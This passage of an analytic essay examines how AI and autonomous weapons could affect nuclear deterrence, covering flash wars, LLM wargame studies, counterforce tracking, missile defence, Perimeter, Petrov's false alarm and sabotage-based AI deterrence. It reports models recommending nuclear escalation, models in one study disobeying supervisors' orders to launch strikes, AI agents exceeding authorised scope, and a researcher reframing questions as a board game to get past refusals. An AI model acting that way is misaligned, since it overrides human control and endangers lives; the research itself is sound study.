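The officers who approved each rule could have thought it sensible. But neither side's officers knew the other side's rules, so they could not test how the two sets would interact. Both systems might pass all their own tests and still produce this result together.

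Whether the fighting grows depends on *r*, the average number of new attacks that each attack sets off. If *r* is below 1, one attack leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, including the first. That is 2 attacks when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the fighting grows until someone intervenes or the weapons run out. If *r* is 1.5 and each round of responses takes 20 seconds, the tenth round contains about 58 attacks and ends after 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

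Distance slows a flash war because most weapons can't hit back within seconds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, for example, needs six minutes to cover ten kilometres. A flash war is most plausible when the two forces are already close together with their weapons ready, as they might be in a crisis.

Deterrence can work again once A's commander has the report. Both governments can see that continuing might lead to nuclear war, and A can stop firing and explain the fault. But B has lost 30 sailors and can't easily check the explanation, since a deliberate attacker might say the same thing. B's leaders might also think doing nothing would invite another attack. People would then be choosing to continue a war that nobody chose to start.

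### The stock market and the Patriot batteries

The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, explained it in a joint report that September. An investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

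In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating this market with orders he meant to cancel. American authorities said he had contributed to the crash, though researchers disagree about how much. His case suggests another danger, that a third country or an armed group might feed automated forces false signals to start a fight.

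The analogy with war fails in several ways. A single exchange could pause trading for everyone, but nobody has that power over two hostile armed forces. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but no one can undo a missile strike. Low share prices attracted buyers, which helped the market recover, whereas an attack seldom gives the other side a reason to calm down. War is also slower than electronic trading, because weapons take time to reach their targets.

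The Patriot incidents of 2003 are closer to war, because the software controlled real missiles. Soon after one battery mistakenly killed two British airmen during the invasion of Iraq, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

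The F-16 incident resembles the exchange between the ship's radar and A's second drone. The pilot took the radar lock as a sign of an imminent attack and responded as pilots normally would. A human made that decision, but a drone could follow the same rule.

These incidents did not escalate, mainly because everyone involved was on the same side. Nobody suspected a deliberate attack, and the coalition's commanders could change the procedures for both the aircraft and the batteries. Two enemies would have neither advantage. The incidents are weak evidence about how a war might start, because this one had already begun. But the batteries made these mistakes even though allied forces carry equipment meant to identify them to each other. Rival forces that share no such equipment would have even less information to prevent similar mistakes.

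### How a small risk adds up

A small risk in each crisis can become a large one over many crises. If the chance of an unintended war is 1 percent per crisis, the chance of getting through 20 crises without one is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent. The chance of at least one such war is therefore about 18 percent.

| Risk in each crisis | Risk over 20 crises | Risk over 50 crises |
|---|---|---|
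| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% |

This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that one crisis does not affect the next. If governments learned from each crisis and cut the risk by a tenth each time, starting from 1 percent, the total risk over 20 crises would be about 8 percent. If they kept automating more of their forces, the total could be higher than 18 percent.

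The risk that a crisis will lead to an unintended war is unknown. Even if 20 crises passed without such a war, the risk could still be as high as 14 percent per crisis, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Deterrence can help by making crises rarer. Halving their number from 20 to 10 would reduce the total risk from 18 to about 10 percent. But if the stability-instability paradox holds, secure nuclear forces could make crises more common and give automated forces more chances to make a mistake.

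### A RAND wargame and the first language models

Wong and colleagues tested some of these ideas with human players in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study for the American research institute RAND. They ran a wargame about a fictional crisis in East Asia involving the United States, its allies and China. The players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could decide how much autonomy to allow.

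Some players gave their systems more autonomy to show resolve. At one point, systems on an autonomous setting used force in a situation the players had not foreseen, when they did not want to fight. A setting meant to strengthen deterrence thus contributed to an escalation that deterrence could not prevent. This was a single exploratory game, and the people running it had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so it illustrates how such an escalation could happen but not how often it would.

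Researchers then began using large language models as the players. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The copies could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

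All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare outliers. Those outliers strongly affected the results because each added 60 points to a country's escalation score, while a show of force added only 4.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models often agreed on the general approach but differed on particular actions. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed. The study's main advantage is its human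 comparison, but the game offered no nuclear options, so its results can't be compared with the rates of nuclear use in the other experiments.

### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

The best-known recent experiment is a tournament that Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, describes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

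On each turn, each model chose from 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender, through conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models also announced what they intended to do, and could lie. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

| Model | Reached the level of limited nuclear use | Reached the level of threats against cities | Reached full nuclear war |
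|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The 95 percent figure may slightly overstate actual use, because two of the options above limited nuclear use are threats, and a game could count even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Three times, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

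Full nuclear war occurred in three cases, and in two of them no model chose it. To represent technical failures and unauthorised acts, the game could replace a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and this rule turned both into full nuclear war. Some of the paper's footnotes contradict the main text and describe full war as the model's own choice. In the third case, Gemini chose full nuclear war.

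The accident rule made unintended escalation common. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, and 86 percent of the games had at least one. At 10 percent per action, 19 such actions would produce at least one accident about 86 percent of the time. Payne chose these probabilities, so they are not estimates of how often real accidents happen. The opponent saw only the more extreme action and did not know it was an accident, a position that closely resembles B's after the flash war in the strait.

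Threats rarely produced restraint. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

The rules and prompts explain at least part of this behaviour. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would usually lose ground unless the opponent conceded more. In one scenario, the models read that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they read that backing down would make their allies defect. A human player who wanted to win might also have escalated under these rules.

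Deadlines also seemed to matter. In games without one, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, its highest action typically fell between threatening cities and issuing a final warning, and its share of wins rose from zero to 75 percent. But the games with deadlines also used different stories, including the one about annihilation, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. There were also only 21 games, so the percentages could change considerably if someone repeated the tournament.

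### Do the models escalate, or do the games make them?

The closest thing to a replication, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), gave a different result. It simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, with AI models as the players. In the first version, the models set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again in a version where one country had new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

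League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause more of the escalation than any built-in tendency of the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they cite, attribute it to the models' training texts, in which arguments for coercion greatly outnumber examples of de-escalation. League and Dawson played only a few games of each version and admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. Both could be right if a model learns from its training how to win through nuclear threats and is then given the objective of winning.

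Jensen and colleagues tried to measure such tendencies on a much larger scale. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios and another 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. By repeating the questions and changing some details, they collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack, but fewer than 2 percent recommended an attack.

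These figures are closer to Payne's than they appear, because he counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. His games had about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 percent of decisions, and each decision were independent, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from Payne's scoring, his scenarios or the way one escalation led to another.

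The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. The models also chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

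Even the language a model reasons in can change its choice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to win a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Five launched in most runs whatever the language or situation. When its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the launch rate in the English runs from 40 to 93 percent. Each condition had only 30 runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

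In Touchent's experiment, a strike carried no risk, so the results show how models behave without deterrence. They shouldn't be used to predict what models would advise when the enemy has nuclear weapons. Together, these experiments don't support a single estimate of how often AI would start a nuclear war. They suggest that models will recommend nuclear threats fairly readily when a task rewards escalation, and that small changes in the task can greatly change what models recommend.

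### From simulated advice to real decisions

No state is known to let a language model decide whether to use force. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. North Korea and Israel are the other two. Payne himself told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, Axios, 2026). The experiments also provide little evidence about a flash war, because a missile battery can react to a radar track without a language model.

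Payne replies that models already advise human strategists. The Pentagon, for example, used Claude in the war with Iran. A model that suggested a nuclear threat could not carry it out, but it might add the threat to the options a leader considers or make it seem more normal.

Another objection is that choices in a simulation have no real consequences. This is a serious problem for wargames with people, who might be far more cautious if real cities were at risk. It is less serious for models, since a model has no life or family to lose in a real war either. Payne suggests that human restraint may depend partly on fear, which models may lack. But models may still respond differently to a game and to a serious request. Touchent found that several refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. His results may therefore overstate how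 readily those models would advise nuclear use in a real crisis.

Payne also expected new versions to replace his three models shortly, so a percentage from one version should not be applied to the next. Still, the general problem has lasted through several generations of models. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models, newer than those in Rivera's experiment, also took catastrophic actions. Some disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

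Outside wargames, AI agents under test also exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026. None involved weapons, so they are evidence about how well developers can confine AI agents, not about how armed systems behave.

The promise of human control is most useful if people are willing to disagree with the software. Erskine and Miller worry that fluent language makes a model's output look like the result of careful judgement, which could make leaders even more likely to defer to it. They don't test this, but experiments with other machines suggest that people can trust them far too much. Robinette and colleagues (2016) set off a fire alarm and had a robot offer to guide people out of a building. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it make mistakes.

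Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Volunteers in a simulated drone mission looked briefly at images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with them, the volunteers changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. No real lives depended on their answers, and trained officers might do better, especially with more time and other sources of information.

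Over many crises, the risk of an unintended war can depend heavily on how often people defer to bad advice. Suppose software wrongly recommends an attack in 1 percent of crises, and that any such attack would start a war. If officers reject 90 percent of those recommendations, the risk over 20 crises is about 2 percent. If they reject only a third, as the volunteers did when the robot contradicted them, the risk is more than 12 percent.

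## Could AI weaken the nuclear forces that deterrence rests on?

AI could make some nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, but it probably won't soon let one major power disarm another with confidence. Claim 1, that nuclear MAD caps any war in which states use autonomous weapons, holds only while both sides can retaliate. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy its rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines, then shoot down most of the missiles that survived. A state that fears such an attack may also automate more of its warning or launch system, which would be dangerous even if AI never made the attack possible.

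### Finding a missile on a truck

A missile silo can't move, so a rival usually knows where it is. Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on trucks, which can hide under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and move at night. In their 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed how AI might find these trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software could learn what a launcher looks like from photographs, including those of Chinese military parades, and search the unexamined material much faster than analysts could. Radar satellites would help because they work in the dark and through cloud. Drones could then keep watching a launcher, as Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

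Horowitz also explains why an attacker that can track a launcher may still fail to destroy it. The attacker has to pass the launcher's position to its forces, and their weapons take time to arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launcher drives away at 50 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,960 square kilometres. If one warhead can disable a launcher up to four kilometres away, it covers about 50 square kilometres, so the attacker would need roughly 40 warheads for a single launcher. If the missile arrived in ten minutes, the attacker would need four or five. Roads would limit where the launcher could go, but the example shows why speed matters as much as detection. The attacker could need only one warhead if it could track the launcher continuously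 and redirect the missile in flight.

The defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, using faster trucks or building decoys. If it has 100 launchers and adds 400 convincing decoys, the attacker has to track 500 vehicles. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, though its rival might see that as the start of a war.

Most of these measures help only if the launchers are on the road. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy them without any tracking. Operation Spiderweb showed that parked bombers are also exposed. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order retaliation. A government can reduce this danger by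 keeping some launchers dispersed at all times, but that is expensive and may alarm its rivals.

### Why destroying 95 percent may not be enough

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent per launcher.

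Even 95 percent is hard to reach, because the attacker has to succeed at several steps in a row. If it finds 98 percent of the launchers, passes on 99 percent of their positions in time and hits 98 percent of those, it destroys about 95 percent of all the launchers.

The calculation also assumes that each success or failure is independent. Suppose instead that the tracking software has a 95 percent chance of working perfectly and a 5 percent chance of being completely fooled by a new kind of decoy. The average number of survivors is still five, but a president who heard only that average would not know that there is now a 5 percent chance that all 100 launchers survive.

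No government can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. It can practise against its own trucks, but it can't test whether it would identify all its rival's decoys, or whether hundreds of weapons would arrive together. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, and Winter-Levy calls acting on such a claim a huge gamble. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack.

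An attacker might try to block the order to retaliate instead of destroying every weapon. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyberattacks may be the most plausible way to do this, because even a bunker 700 metres underground depends on digital networks. But the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network. According to the online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, nuclear command systems have many backups, and an attack on these systems would probably delay retaliation by minutes or hours, which could still give the attacker time to destroy more weapons.

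### Searching the ocean

Submarines are harder to find than trucks, mainly because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. So searchers depend largely on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean also distorts sound, ships add noise, and engineers design modern submarines to be quiet. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

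AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. A navy could place the sensors at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to detect passing submarines. British and Chinese missile submarines have to use known chokepoints. But a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be 240 kilometres away a day later, so something would have to follow it to keep track of it.

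Underwater drones could try to track submarines, but a small drone has little room for batteries and can't easily send data through water. Horowitz concludes that tracking submarines closely would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. The defender could also jam the sensors, feed them false data or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

An attacker that found a submarine would still have to destroy it before it fired. If the attacker knew only roughly where the submarine was, it might have to spread nuclear warheads over a large area of ocean. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes this as a particular problem for China, which has only about 600 warheads.

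The attacker's main advantage is that there are few submarines to find. Most nuclear states keep only a fraction of theirs on patrol, and those in port are fixed targets. If three are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, it has a 73 percent chance of destroying all three. That is far better than its 0.6 percent chance against 100 launchers, but missing one submarine could be much worse than missing one launcher, because a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

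According to Pimpale, the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. The survival of missile submarines therefore depends on how well their designers and crews stay ahead of the searchers, as well as on ocean physics.

### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike by stopping the few missiles that survive it. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of a hit at 55 percent. The United States could fire eight interceptors at each of five missiles carrying one warhead each. If every shot were independent, the chance of any warhead getting through would be less than 1 percent.

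Decoys change this result. Space has no air to slow a light decoy, so it flies alongside the heavier warhead. If each of the five missiles releases nine decoys that look like its warhead, the defender faces 50 objects and can fire at only 44. On average, between two and three of the five warheads arrive.

An interceptor can avoid most decoys by hitting the missile soon after launch, when it is still a single, relatively slow target. But the interceptor has to be nearby, and one in orbit spends most of its time over the wrong place, so the defender needs a huge number of them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a figure of more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18. At that ratio, even the roughly 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale imagines could stop only about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles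 accelerated faster.

The space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome would have so little time that their designers have a reason to make them autonomous. Emil Michael hopes for 90 seconds. Suppose sensors need 30 of those to confirm the launch, leaving 60 for the interceptor's flight. If a person takes 20 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor can travel only two-thirds as far and cover four-ninths of the area, so the United States would need about 2.25 times as many interceptors. Letting them fire without approval would save a lot of money, but an enemy could still overwhelm them with enough missiles.

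Rivals would also have time to respond. The Trump administration has estimated that Golden Dome would take three years to build, which the essay describes as optimistic. In that time, they could add warheads, sabotage the project or develop other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as torpedoes.

### Would second strikes survive a large lead in AI?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI, because an attacker would have to solve several very hard problems at once while the defender kept changing them. Pimpale thinks a large enough lead in AI could overcome these problems. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s and considers only the United States and China as possible attackers. AI would do most of the design work for new satellites, weapons and interceptors, making them far cheaper. He estimates that the leading country might take two to five years to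 build what it needed for a disarming strike.

No part of Pimpale's plan has to work perfectly, because a surprise attack destroys most of the enemy's weapons and missile defence stops most of the rest. This partly answers the problem of the five surviving launchers, but the attacker has to trust two systems it has never tested together in war. Pimpale also expects more accurate weapons to allow smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack. He assesses whether the attack is technically possible, not whether a government would order it.

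The disagreement depends heavily on whether the attacker can develop new methods faster than the defender can adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that rapid progress could open "windows of vulnerability". Software that got more information out of existing satellite images would be especially worrying, because a rival might not know it existed. New interceptors and undersea sensors would be much easier to notice.

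Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space. Hiding the construction and testing of 100,000 interceptors would be much harder. Pimpale also acknowledges that AI can't speed up research indefinitely, because people still have to carry out physical experiments. Since he considers missile defence essential to the plan, these are strong reasons to expect defenders to get some warning.

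*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these views, arguing that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, and that the value of this time depends on how the country can use it. China has its own AI industry and could probably protect its forces even if it fell behind. Russia has many more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, so its position might weaken over time. Smaller nuclear states would be in the most danger, because an attacker would have fewer weapons to find and intercept. This ranking is more plausible than a single prediction for every nuclear state, but it rests on arguments about future technology rather than on tests.

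### The dispute over Perimeter

A state that fears losing its nuclear forces can react dangerously even if the fear is mistaken. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), a collection of essays from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, warns that a government might adopt untested technology just because it believed a rival's AI could defeat its retaliation. This fits Horowitz's argument that less secure states will be more tempted to automate.

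In 1974 the Soviet Union began developing Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed its leaders or cut their communications. Perimeter used rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. It entered service in 1985 or 1986, depending on the account. Experts agree on the purpose of these rockets but disagree about how much the rest of the system could do without people.

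| Source | Who or what would order retaliation if the leaders didn't respond |
|---|---|
| John Borrie, in the SIPRI collection | Duty officers in a protected bunker, after a separate system called Dead Hand gave them authority |
| Petr Topychkanov, in the SIPRI collection | Perimeter itself could, after asking several levels of command and receiving no answer |
| *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book edited by Pavel Podvig | People, because only the command rockets ever became operational |
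| David Hoffman, in a report by ABC News | People, because Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic Dead Hand but rejected it |

Borrie treats Dead Hand and Perimeter as different systems, while Topychkanov says no open Russian source supports the name Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who helped build Perimeter, described several steps involving both people and machines. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials first had to turn the system on. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion, and tried to contact the leadership if it found any.

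Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News that it was meant to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders. A leader who received an uncertain warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if he died. "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake," Hoffman said. A leader who planned to launch on warning, before any warhead landed, would instead have to act on the uncertain report.

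Perimeter's requirement for a nuclear explosion is a safeguard because a false radar signal alone could not start the launch process, though an accidental explosion during a communications failure might. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter the Americans.

Russia suspended the system in 1995 but later restored it. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) mentions unconfirmed claims that the system uses AI software but says its real capabilities are unknown.

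Automating the launch order does not protect the weapons. In 2018 Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, warned that Perimeter would be ineffective if the United States put medium-range missiles in Europe, because too few Russian weapons might survive to retaliate. If AI made those weapons easier to find, Perimeter would have the same problem.

### A torpedo that can go around missile defences

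Poseidon, Russia's long-range nuclear torpedo, is a different response to the same fear. Soviet scientists considered a similar weapon in the 1950s but could not fit a reactor into it, which limited its range to about 30 kilometres. According to Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*, Russia revived the idea in the early 2000s because it feared American missile defences. A torpedo avoids them by travelling underwater.

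*Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry the Poseidon torpedo, was undergoing sea trials. It can carry up to six Poseidons, and Russia plans to build about 30 of the torpedoes. The trials show that Russia is serious about the weapon, but they don't show that the torpedo works.

Many of its published characteristics are also uncertain. Volný's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* gives a claimed range of about 10,000 kilometres, a speed of 100 to 185 kilometres an hour and an explosive power of anywhere from 2 to 100 megatons. Experts disagree about whether it could cause the "radioactive tsunami" that some accounts describe. It may be noisy enough at high speed for NATO to detect.

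At those speeds, Poseidon would take about two to four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, with no crew on board. If officers choose the target before launch, it is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, because its software only steers it there. But leaders who changed their minds might struggle to stop it, since radio signals barely penetrate seawater. They can't recall a ballistic missile either, but its flight takes only about half an hour, which leaves them much less time to discover a mistake.

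Connecting Poseidon to Perimeter would be even riskier. Honrada's *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши* cites a suggestion from a 2022 article in the American naval journal *Proceedings* that the torpedo could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter. This is an outside analyst's speculation, and there is no public evidence that Russia has connected the two.

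### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system called Oko reported five missiles approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to decide what to tell his superiors. He doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He and his team checked other information but could not be certain, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. It was false, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile exhaust.

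It is hard to know how close this came to war. Horowitz thinks a nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Topychkanov points out in Boulanin's collection that Petrov had no authority to launch anything and that other warning systems did not support the alert. His superiors might therefore have caught the error, but they would have had only minutes.

Oko's designers planned a visual channel that would let an operator help assess the situation, but later removed it. According to Ryabikhin, they argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the software, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. That argument is reasonable for a familiar task, but Petrov's main evidence was that an attack with five missiles made no political sense, and software that checked only for missile exhaust could not have taken that into account.

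AI might recognise such reflections better than the Soviet software did. But its developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones. An officer might also trust it more than Petrov trusted Oko, and so be less likely to question an alarm.

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose a real attack is under way during one in every 10,000 checks. The system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks when there is no attack. A million checks would produce these results:

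| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 99 | 1 |
| No attack | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms, about 9 percent, are genuine. An officer who heard that the system was "99 percent accurate" might assume that most of them were. Detecting every real attack would barely help, because the false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would make about half the alarms genuine.

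A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both are as accurate as the sensor in the example and both raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 99 percent. In November 1979, an American command centre received false data showing a Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Operators discovered the error by checking the radars separately. If one AI program processed the data from both sensors, a single fault could produce two alarms that seemed to confirm each other. The United States and China endorsed human control in 2024, but it would be much less useful if the person in charge had no other evidence.

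How leaders should interpret an alarm also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raised the chance of a real attack to one in 100, about 91 percent of alarms from a single sensor would be genuine. Leaders would have good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but about 9 percent would still be false.

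## Could threats of sabotage restrain the race for the most powerful AI?

Threats of sabotage could slow the race for the most powerful AI, but they probably couldn't stop it for long, and carrying them out could start a war between nuclear powers. Claim 3, that such threats will restrain AI development, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. No government appears to have adopted the paper's proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as policy.

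### Why rivals might not wait

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning and answer the proposal's critics. They argue that if the United States were about to build superintelligence alone, Chinese leaders would fear that it could design new weapons, including missile defences good enough to cancel China's nuclear deterrent, faster than China could respond. American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure them. China would also be in danger if the United States lost control of the system. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt ask readers to imagine the reverse, with Beijing ahead of the American laboratories.

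Hendrycks and Khoja think a country would most plausibly gain such a lead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. A lead of a few months might then grow very quickly. The size of the lead matters more than who finishes first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States dominant. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good, China would probably remain a great power.

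The argument also holds that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced models need data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals therefore have a motive and the means to attack, and a state that understands this should hold back.

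### From spying to missile strikes

States would begin with the mildest measures and escalate if a rival continued.

| Step | What a state might do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out how far the rival has got | The same spies could steal the technology |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt a training run so that the model fails | Better security could prevent it |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre's computers | The rival may repair them or retaliate |
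| Physical attack | Destroy a data centre with missiles | It could start a war |

Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating into a wider conflict. Governments would explain the steps of escalation in advance and discuss which AI projects they consider intolerable. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed few civilians, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like a drastic escalation. They would learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Eventually they might accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja say the simplest versions of MAIM need no treaty, but they expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to negotiate one.

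Deterrence through sabotage would be hard for governments to accept, because each has to leave its most valuable AI project exposed to its main rival. That exposure could also help terrorists steal a powerful model, since the security needed to stop them would probably make sabotage harder as well.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

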